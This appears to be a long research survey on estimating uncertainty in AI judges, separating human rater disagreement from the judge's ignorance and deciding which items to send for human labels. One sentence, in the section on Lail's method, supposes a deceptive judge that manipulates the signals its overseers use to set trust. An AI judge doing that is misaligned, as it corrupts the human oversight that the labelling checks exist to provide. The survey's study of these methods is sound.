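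The method uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the judge's hidden state after its last word, to predict the chance that the verdict is right. The team trained the probe with the Brier score on 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions and 10,200 pairs with human preferences. For a fine-tuned judge based on Llama 70B, the probe had an ECE of 0.018 on the checkable questions, compared with 0.074 for the judge's stated confidence. On the preference pairs, the probe had an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.120 for stated confidence. The probe's probabilities were too low on RewardBench, an easier benchmark that it hadn't seen in training. Its ECE there was 0.140 for the same judge, compared with 0.078 for stated confidence.

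The probe learns to predict whether the judge's verdict matches the label, both for mathematics solutions and for preference pairs. A probability of 60% therefore suggests the judge is likely to make errors on mathematics solutions, but on preference pairs it may only reflect disagreement among the human annotators.

The paper also suggests giving uncertain verdicts less weight when training other models on them. That makes sense if the judge may have marked a wrong solution as correct. On preference pairs, however, it would reduce the influence of the items people disagree about, which conflicts with the aim of preserving diversity. A developer who wants to keep that diversity could instead train on an estimate of how people split, like those from Li and colleagues' judges, but would first have to know that the 60% reflects disagreement among people.

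## A second doctor's opinion: telling a divided pool from an ignorant judge

One label per item cannot show whether a judge's 60% reflects a divided pool or the judge's own ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows that a second person's answer on the same items can distinguish the two, and explains why using the example of X-rays.

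Suppose a model predicts the chance that a doctor will recommend a cast after seeing a scan, and it predicts 50% for each scan in a large group. Every scan in the group might be ambiguous, with half of all doctors recommending a cast for each one. Or half the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. The predictions are calibrated in both cases because half of the doctors' answers are "cast".

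If one doctor reads each scan, the hospital gets the same even mix of yes and no in both cases, however many scans it collects. If two doctors read each scan independently, they always agree on clear scans but disagree half the time on ambiguous ones, where the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely.

### Splitting the variance

Most groups lie between these extremes, and the share of pairs that disagree shows where. Let p be the share of doctors who would call for a cast on a particular scan, and let m be the average of p over the group, which is what a calibrated model reports. Code an answer as 1 for "cast" and 0 otherwise. One doctor's answer on a randomly chosen scan then has variance m(1 − m), and this splits into two parts:

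m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is m minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the p² terms and leaves m − m².

The average of p(1 − p) measures how much doctors disagree about the same scan. The variance of p measures the model's ignorance, because it reflects differences among scans that the model gives the same forecast. Two doctors disagree on a scan with probability 2p(1 − p), since either doctor could be the one saying yes. The share of pairs that disagree is therefore twice the average of p(1 − p).

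If the forecast is 50% and the doctors disagree on 30% of the scans, the total variance is 0.25. Disagreement accounts for 0.15 of this, and the judge's ignorance for the remaining 0.10. With 200 scans, both figures have a standard error of about 0.016.

Ordinary calibration measures miss the 0.10 because they compare averages within a group. This error is known as grouping loss, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) offers ways to estimate it.

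### Letting a model peek at one answer

Ahdritz and colleagues credit the two-label case to Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*. The paper compares a model to a student who can copy from a neighbour. The model is trained to predict two people's answers to the same item, and it sees one answer before it predicts the other. Because the two people answered independently, seeing the first answer should change the model's forecast of the second only if the model can't already predict how the pool splits.

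The size of the change gives the variance directly. If m′ is the forecast of "cast" after the model has seen one doctor say "cast", then

variance of p = m × (m′ − m)

In the group where pairs of doctors disagree on 30% of scans, both say "cast" on 35%. If one doctor says "cast", the chance that the other does too is 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.10, as before.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of answers if and only if it gives the right variance. They call this second-order calibration, and it limits how far the forecast can be from the pool's real split. Among items with forecast m and variance V, at least 95% have a true share within √(V / 0.05) of m. For a variance of 0.001, that limit is about 14 percentage points, but for a variance of 0.10 it exceeds 100 points and is useless.

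They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, and on a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture. The table compares the error each method estimated for its own forecasts with the actual error, both measured as squared differences summed over the categories.

| Method | Photographs: expected error | Photographs: actual error | Harder version: expected error | Harder version: actual error |
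|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Spread among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks were equally confident on both versions, although their error nearly tripled. They were trained on the same kind of data and missed the same things, much like the nine AI judges on Kohli's panel. Training on pairs gave an accurate estimate in both cases without making the forecasts worse.

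### The same split with entropy

Many researchers measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. With H for entropy, the split is

H(m) = average of H(p) + [H(m) − average of H(p)]

The average of H(p) measures the disagreement among doctors. The part in brackets measures the model's ignorance and equals the average KL divergence between each scan's split and the group's average split.

Pairs of labels are not enough to separate disagreement from ignorance when both are measured in entropy. For example, two groups of scans could both have a forecast of 50% and 30% disagreement between pairs. In group A, doctors split 82/18 on every scan, for a cast on half of them and against it on the other half. In group B, they split evenly on 60% of the scans and are unanimous on the rest, half for a cast and half against. In both groups, disagreement contributes 0.15 to the variance and ignorance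 contributes 0.10. The total entropy is also 1 bit in both, but disagreement contributes 0.69 bits in group A and 0.60 in group B. Three labels per scan are not enough to distinguish the groups either. With four, the doctors would split two against two on 13.5% of the scans in group A and 22.5% in group B.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize second-order calibration to any number of labels. Their model returns several possible splits of the pool, with a weight on each, instead of one probability. For a group of ambiguous scans, it should put all the weight on 50%. For clear scans that it can't tell apart, it should put half the weight on 0% and half on 100%. For group B, it should put 60% of the weight on an even split and 20% on each extreme. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all items that receive the same forecast, the frequencies of the pool's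 actual splits match the weights.

They prove, without assumptions about the data, that such a model's estimates of rater disagreement are correct on average over items with the same forecast. The guarantee does not extend to single items. In group B the model would report 0.60 bits of disagreement for every scan, although the true value is 1 bit for most scans and zero for the others. To do better, it would have to learn to tell the scans apart.

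A model can also get the amount of disagreement right while getting every answer wrong. If doctors are unanimous on every scan and a model confidently predicts the wrong answer each time, it still correctly estimates zero disagreement. Higher-order calibration rules this model out because it also requires the predicted splits to match the doctors' actual splits.

Nobody can observe a pool's exact split, so Ahdritz and colleagues approximate it with k independent labels per item. Their simplest procedure groups items by an ordinary model's forecast, for example all scans with forecasts between 60% and 65%. They then collect k labels for each item in a sample from each group, and the observed splits replace the single forecast for the whole group.

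As the number of labels per item, k, grows, the recorded splits approach the true ones, and the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. For yes/no labels, the proof limits the average gap between recorded and true shares to about 35 percentage points with two labels and 5 points with a hundred. The two-label limit is high because two labels can only give a share of 0%, 50% or 100%. If doctors split evenly on every scan, a quarter of the pairs will show 0% and another quarter 100%, so the splits will seem to vary between scans when they don't.

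*ProbabilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark that generates its labels from known probabilities. On its credit-risk task, a model fitted to two labels per item predicted pairs of labels with an error of only 0.017, but its forecast was 0.144 away from the true distribution of probabilities.

Two labels are still enough for the variance split, which depends only on the averages of p and p². The disagreement can be estimated by counting the pairs that disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimating it within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes about 600 pairs in each group, by a standard bound on sampling error, which could be feasible for a project with a few groups. By the theorem in Ahdritz and colleagues' paper, the same estimate would take about 65,000 pairs in each group.

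### What more labels bought on images

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their procedure on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten people's labels for the emotion it shows. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by predicted category and confidence, and used half the images to calibrate and half to test. The table gives the average error in the estimated entropy of the raters' labels.

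| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not tested |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not possible |

One label per face can't show any disagreement, so the error in estimating the entropy of the raters' labels is as large as the entropy itself, which averages about 0.6. On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble of eight networks did no better (0.308) than a single network with two labels per image.

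Part of the large error with two labels comes from how the procedure computes entropy. If raters split evenly on an image, two labels will agree half the time, giving an entropy of zero, and disagree half the time, giving 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value. The errors at the bottom of each column would be somewhat larger if measured against the whole pool, because the "true" entropy came from the same 50 or 10 labels per image and so shares the estimate's sampling bias.

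The pictures with the highest ratio of ignorance to disagreement mostly show objects at odd angles or cropped closely. People identify them easily, and a developer could improve the model on them. The pictures with the lowest ratio are mostly blurred or ambiguous, but a few look clear, including one of a cat in a person's arms that still divided the raters.

### When a second opinion misleads

The formula assumes that the two labels are independent draws from the same pool. If every scan in a group splits doctors evenly but the second doctor copies the first doctor's answer 40% of the time, they will disagree on 30% of the scans instead of 50%. The formula then gives 0.10 for the model's ignorance when the true figure is zero.

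Raters can also be alike without copying each other. Imagine that half the hospitals always choose a cast for ambiguous scans and half never do. If both readers of a scan work at the same hospital, they will always agree, and the ambiguous scans will look clear. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes a method for finding groups of experts who tend to answer alike, and the method recovered the groups in synthetic data. A project that controls its own labelling can address this more easily by assigning both raters at random from the whole pool.

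Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a large AI model could supply the repeated labels when a developer trains a smaller one on its answers. That works, but the disagreement term then describes how much the large model's answers vary, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. Some questions have no second label, such as whether a patient recovers, because the outcome happens only once.

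The number of items that the proof requires grows in proportion to the number of ways an item's labels can fall, ignoring order. That number rises with both the labels per item and the categories. Ten yes/no labels can fall in 11 ways, ten choices among A, B and a tie in 66, and ten choices among ten categories in 92,378. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how a project with a fixed budget should divide it between more labels per item and more items.

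Careless mistakes also count as disagreement. If every scan is easy to read but each doctor ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, two doctors will disagree on 9.5% of the scans. The formula then attributes about 0.05 of the 0.25 to differences of opinion, even though there are none.

Genuine disagreement can also shrink, because it is irreducible only for the question as asked. Doctors who split over whether a bone "needs a cast" might agree if the hospital defined the phrase or gave them a second view of the bone. Clearer rules similarly raised agreement on Nakamura and colleagues' political texts. A developer who finds that most of a judge's uncertainty is disagreement should read some of the items before concluding that the disagreement comes from the people rather than from unclear wording or missing information.

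### Objections to the two-way split

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes this point more generally, arguing that what counts as reducible depends on the loss function, how the model learns and how the new data are gathered. It finds the term "aleatoric uncertainty" used for four quantities that need not be equal, including the spread of the training labels, the spread of the test labels and any uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data.

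The paper mainly criticizes the common practice of applying the entropy formula to a model's own beliefs. It tested the formula on models simple enough that the researchers could compute exactly how much the models' uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. The formula's ignorance term was often far off when data were scarce, because a model that has seen little data also predicts future data badly. That term was still better than total entropy for choosing which items to label next, probably because that choice depends on what the model learns from the next few labels, not on what it would learn from unlimited data.

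The label-pair method avoids part of this criticism because it checks forecasts against real people's answers. But more training may not remove the ignorance it finds. If the doctors have examined the patients and the model gets only the scans, the doctors may agree with one another on each of several cases that the model can't tell apart. The formula counts the model's uncertainty about these cases as ignorance, but training on more scans won't remove it.

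The paper proposes replacing the two-way split with an approach that starts from the decision to be made. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, which is variance for squared error and entropy for the log score. The choice of loss changes how groups A and B compare. Ignorance makes up 40% of the uncertainty in both groups when measured by variance, but 31% in group A and 40% in group B when measured by entropy.

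Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. A doctor who has to treat a patient now, with nobody to ask, faces the same 50% probability whatever the source.

Separating disagreement from ignorance becomes useful when the judge can do something other than forecast. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) considers three options: use the model's forecast, accept a penalty to consult a source that knows how the pool is split, or abstain for a fixed penalty. In the group with 30% disagreement, the model's forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the better source's is 0.15 plus the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better than using the forecast only if that penalty is below 0.10, and if every scan is ambiguous, asking is never better. A single human reviewer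 is not such a source, because one person's vote doesn't show how the pool is split.

Peale and colleagues found that their method didn't always beat simpler rules. They expect it to help when human disagreement and the model's ignorance are not too closely correlated. If the model's ignorance is highest on the items that divide people, total uncertainty picks out much the same items as either one alone, and collecting extra labels to separate the two helps little.

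### Asking a language model which kind it faces

It would take less work to ask the model why it is unsure. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models this way on more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, label the question ambiguous or lacking information, or label it sound but beyond the model's abilities. Some questions were designed to have no definite answer. On the others, the paper counted a model as having reached its limit whenever it failed to answer correctly.

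The scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which rise when a model catches the relevant cases and fall when it raises false alarms. A model that never answered and picked between the two declarations at random, with equal odds, would score 50 on both. One that always declared the question faulty would score 67 for spotting faulty questions and zero for recognizing its own limits.

| Model | Knowledge: faulty question | Knowledge: own limits | Reasoning: faulty question | Reasoning: own limits |
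|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Many of the scores for faulty questions are therefore only slightly better than a model would get by always blaming the question. Models also sometimes blamed themselves when the question was at fault. One question asked how much chocolate two people made together but left out how much either of them made. Models introduced symbols for the missing amounts, then blamed themselves for failing to work them out. They also blamed answerable questions. When asked which phrase someone had removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008, models that didn't know the answer often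 called the question vague.

Ren and colleagues report that thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, often made attribution worse. Across five sizes of Qwen3, the thinking version had a lower average score on mathematics at every size, but a higher one on knowledge questions at four of the five. They suggest that heavy training on solvable problems leads models to proceed as if a solution exists and, when they can't find it, to attribute the failure to the question.

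Ren and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, including some they had made too hard or incomplete, and rewarded both correct answers and correct declarations. Training raised the models' scores for recognizing their own limits on reasoning tasks from 23.3 to 53.5 for one and from 18.7 to 60.8 for the other, with no loss of accuracy.

Models newer than these 18 may do better. The benchmark also leaves out questions that are both faulty and too hard, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge are common in practice. A faulty question also differs from a divided pool, because people can disagree about a perfectly clear question. None of the models had to predict whether a second person would give the same answer as the first.

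## Dice and sentence pairs: escalating only what the judge does not know

Few projects have two independent labels for every item. More often, a project has a judge's forecast for every item and a few human labels. In September 2026, Lail, of Composo AI, published a method that combines the two. For each item, it estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among raters and how much from the judge's ignorance, so that a project can use its human labels where the judge lacks knowledge. The method needs the judge's answers but not its weights or hidden states, so it works with any model a developer can query.

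### A forecast that counts as labels

The judge reads an item and predicts what share of the pool would choose each label. Lail counts this forecast as a certain number of human labels, called the trust. If the judge predicts 70% "yes" and 30% "no" and the trust is 5, the forecast counts as 3.5 votes for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". If three raters have labelled the item and two of them chose "no", the totals become 4.5 for "yes" and 3.5 for "no". The total evidence, which is the trust plus the number of real labels, is 8, so the updated forecast for "yes" is 4.5 / 8, or 56%.

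A regression sets the trust for each item, which determines the weight of the judge's forecast but doesn't change the forecast itself. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much the forecast changes when the prompt is reworded, how many labels the item has, and how closely the item resembles others that people have labelled. The regression is fitted to make the labels collected so far as probable as possible.

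Items with only one label don't help fit the trust, because a 70% forecast gives the first label a 70% chance of being "yes" at any level of trust. When the forecast is 50%, two raters should agree 60% of the time if the trust is 4, but only 50.5% of the time if it is 99. The more often raters agree beyond what the forecast implies, the lower the trust should be. The method still needs second labels, but the regression has only a handful of coefficients, and Lail considers a few hundred labelled items enough to fit them.

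### Three items

The updated forecast's entropy splits into disagreement and ignorance by the same formula as in the X-ray example. The variance of the belief about the pool's split is another measure of ignorance. For an item with two possible labels and a forecast of m, it is

m(1 − m) / (evidence + 1)

Suppose the forecast for "yes" is 50% on items A and B, but the evidence is 99 for A and only 4 for B. On item C, the forecast is 90% and the evidence is 4.

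| Item | Forecast | Evidence | Entropy (bits) | Entropy from disagreement | Entropy from ignorance | Variance of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| B | 50% | 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| C | 90% | 4 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

A project that escalates the items with the highest entropy treats A and B alike and leaves C for last. By either measure of ignorance, B comes first, then C, then A. (Lail's version of the variance adds up the terms for all labels, which doubles these figures but keeps the order.)

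The benefit of one more label differs even more. It is expected to reduce the variance by 0.01 on B, 0.0036 on C and 0.000025 on A, so the expected reduction is 400 times as large on B as on A.

This ranking is only as good as the trust values. If the regression gives a bad forecast a trust of 99, the project won't send that item to raters and so won't discover the mistake. Lail acknowledges that the method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals behind its trust. Labelling a random sample alongside the ranked items would catch some of these errors.

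The method also has no advantage over ranking by entropy when all items have the same evidence, because ranking by entropy and ranking by ignorance then give nearly the same order. Lail confirmed this in a simulation of 2,000 items built to satisfy the model's assumptions. When the items differed only in their number of labels, from 0 to 10, ranking by entropy reduced error by about 35% less than the best choice of items would have. When the number of labels was also equal, it did as well as ranking by ignorance.

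### Five hundred dice

Lail checked the two estimates against simulated three-sided dice, whose true splits were known exactly. One roll stands for one random rater's label, and a heavily weighted die stands for a pool of raters who mostly agree. Each of the 500 dice had a description that gave no information, a weak hint, the direction of the weighting, or nearly complete information.

The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of the three models in the series announced in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It read each description, predicted how 100 rolls would fall and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Lail then revealed up to ten rolls of each die as labels. The table shows the rank correlation of each estimate with the two true quantities.

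| Estimate | True disagreement (entropy of the die) | True error of the updated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its own quantity and had little relation to the other. Averaged over the dice, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052 as the number of rolls increased, while the estimate of disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

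The test favoured the regression, because its inputs included the type of description, which largely determines how wrong the judge is. In an ordinary project, nobody marks the items by how much the judge knows about them. The dice experiment also can't show whether ranking by ignorance finds better items to label than ranking by entropy. This judge predicted equal odds when it had no information, so its entropy was already a good guide to its error (a correlation of 0.57).

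The judge's stated confidence was no guide at all:

| Description | Average error of the forecast (0 to 2) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the weighting | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Nearly complete information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The paper reports the third-row error as 0.34 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix. The other rows match, and the conclusion is the same with either figure. Lail also calls the confidence calibrated when the judge has nearly complete information, but the table shows confidence of only 14.8 for almost exact forecasts. The high confidence on dice with no description may come from an assumption that dice are fair. A hint that the die was weighted removed nearly all the confidence but left the error unchanged.

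Rewording the prompt did not help identify the judge's poor forecasts either. When Lail reworded it in three ways, the predicted probabilities differed by less than 0.002 on average for every type of description, including those where the forecasts were far off.

### Which sentence pairs to label

Lail then tested the method on human labels, using the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. Lail split each pair's 100 labels into two halves, drew both the starting labels (between 0 and 10 per pair) and any additional ones from the first half, and measured error against the second. The judge's forecasts were off by an average of 0.458 in Manhattan distance, while the two halves of human labels differed from each other by only 0.158. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100.

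Each rule in the table selected a tenth of the pairs (311) for more labels. The second column gives the total reduction in error on those pairs.

| Pairs sent to raters first | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance, measured by entropy | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels in hand | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Largest variance of the belief | 12.1 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
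| Highest entropy of the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy of the updated forecast | 6.9 |

Ranking sentence pairs by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking them by the entropy of its forecast. But entropy did no better than random choice, and labelling the pairs that had the fewest labels did almost as well as the full method (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1).

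The simple rule did so well because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five labels. The evidence therefore depended almost entirely on the number of labels, rising from 5 for a pair with none to 15 for a pair with ten. On an evenly split pair, the first label reduces the variance about seven times as much as the eleventh.

The headline figure of 15.0 also needs some discounting because it comes from the best of several rules. Before the experiment, Lail planned to judge the method by the rule that picks the largest expected gain, and that rule's advantage over entropy was inconclusive (4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4). The best rule's advantage over entropy grew from 6.8 to 12.8 when Lail escalated a fifth of the pairs instead of a tenth, but it was inconclusive at smaller budgets. The gains are also modest in absolute terms, since 15.0 units over 311 pairs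 is an average reduction of 0.048 per pair.

Ranking by entropy wastes labels partly because it favours items that people disagree about. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates answer quality from human labels and AI verdicts together. In its data, the human labels had an average entropy of 0.42, out of a possible 1.10, in the fifth of items where the model's entropy was lowest, and 0.84 in the fifth where it was highest.

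When some items already have labels, the ChaosNLI result supports the cheap practice of buying the next labels for items that have few. The result is much less informative about a project that starts with no human labels on its new items. Evidence then varies only if trust varies, and the dice experiment was the only test with a real judge in which trust varied much. Lail says that a proper test needs items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge and have many labels each, and that no public dataset offers both. Both experiments also used a single judge model, and the intervals don't show how the method would do on new items.

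### Reporting the split

Ranking items by how little the judge knows about them puts item A last in line for labels, but the project still has to decide what to do with it. The simplest choice is to report that raters are divided. A developer comparing two chatbots can use the split directly, by counting an item as 0.7 of a win for the first chatbot if 70% of raters prefer that chatbot's answer.

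People who have to act on a case also seem to want to see the split, provided the case itself is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs what a clinician should see when an AI system hands over a case. When several treatments had good evidence and none was clearly better, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the AI to make no recommendation. When the system had seen too few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation.

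The options are withheld in the second case because clinicians tend to defer to an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. The survey measured preferences rather than the quality of decisions, and most respondents came from a single hospital system. A substantial minority wanted to see the options even when the system lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Clarifying the item or the rubric

Making the question clearer resolves some disagreements between raters. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested this on ambiguous sentence pairs with the same three labels as ChaosNLI. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.12 on the original pairs and 0.67 after the researchers rewrote them to allow only one reading. On average, 93.7% of the raters accepted all the intended readings of a sentence as plausible, which shows that they could see the ambiguity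 themselves.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of medical conversations, where physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

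Missing context and unclear phrasing explained about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The most that any predictor could explain is well below 100%, because most cases had only two physicians and chance largely determines whether they disagree. If physicians split 95/5 on half the cases and 70/30 on the other half, knowing every split exactly would explain only 14% of the variance.

The remedy for disagreement has to depend on its cause. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separately measured how unsure each rater was about an item and how much raters differed from one another. They added context to items that left individual raters unsure, and had a group discuss the items on which raters differed and write new guidelines. On the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% in a word-similarity task and 11.2% in a toxic-comment task. But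 adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement in both tasks, by 2.1% and 3.5%.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to have AI judges do this work, using five judges from three companies. An editor model split each rubric into clauses and, without using any human labels, rewrote the ones on which the judges' verdicts differed most. On the news summaries in SummEval, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's α) rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced little of this gain, so choosing the contested ones mattered.

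Agreement with the human experts did not improve, however, with rank correlation changing by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The editor model probably settled each unclear clause in a way the other models could easily follow, but nobody had checked whether people read the clause that way. Consensus among judges is therefore poor evidence that the rewritten rubric means what its owner intended.

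### Handing the choice to someone with authority

When raters differ over values, as with contested hate speech, the choice belongs to whoever writes the rules. OpenAI has made such choices in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how the models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and chose which disagreements to address by changing the document.

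Another option is to decide whose judgments should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a developer chooses the characteristics of the raters on a jury. The system predicts how each juror would label the item and combines the predictions into a verdict. The developer still makes a value judgment, but has to state it explicitly in the jury's composition, which others can then criticize. The verdict is only as good as the system's model of each rater.

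### Sending items to people because they are contested

Lail advises against escalating items on which raters genuinely disagree. That is good advice if escalating means getting one more label, since another label on item A changes almost nothing. The strongest argument for involving people in such cases is that they can do more than label the item.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that raters who work alone and never give reasons cannot learn from one another. They describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. If the other evaluators miss the risk, a majority vote treats her as an outlier. If she can explain her answer, the others may change theirs. A judge that perfectly predicts how the raters split would still report her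 view as a small minority, because it predicts the answers raters give before hearing each other.

Fazelpour and Fleisher don't claim that all dissent is valuable, or that adding raters from a particular demographic group is enough to supply the missing knowledge. They also accept that discussion is slow and can cause conflict. One less demanding alternative they suggest is to collect written reasons along with the labels and show them to other raters. Their case is mostly theoretical, although the guidelines that came out of discussion in Chen and Zhang's experiment reduced disagreement.

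Another argument, from LaRocco and colleagues, is that the clinician who made the final decision is more naturally responsible for a bad outcome in a genuinely ambiguous case, while the developer is more plausibly responsible for one caused by the system's ignorance. But no clinician makes that decision if nobody reviews the ambiguous case.

People can't deliberate over every item they disagree on, so the choice of which to escalate should also depend on the stakes. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) proposed sending an outside panel cases that are both significant, for example because they threaten someone's safety or affect many people, and difficult, with strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up. Under these criteria, disagreement is a reason to escalate an item, whereas under a label budget it would be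 a reason not to.

A project can use both ordinary labeling and panel discussion if it does them in the right order. Item A has an estimated probability of about 95% of a split between 40/60 and 60/40, so a panel would almost certainly be discussing a contested question. Item B has the same forecast, but its estimated probability of such a split is only about 30%. A few ordinary labels on B may show that nearly everyone agrees, and they cost far less than a discussion.
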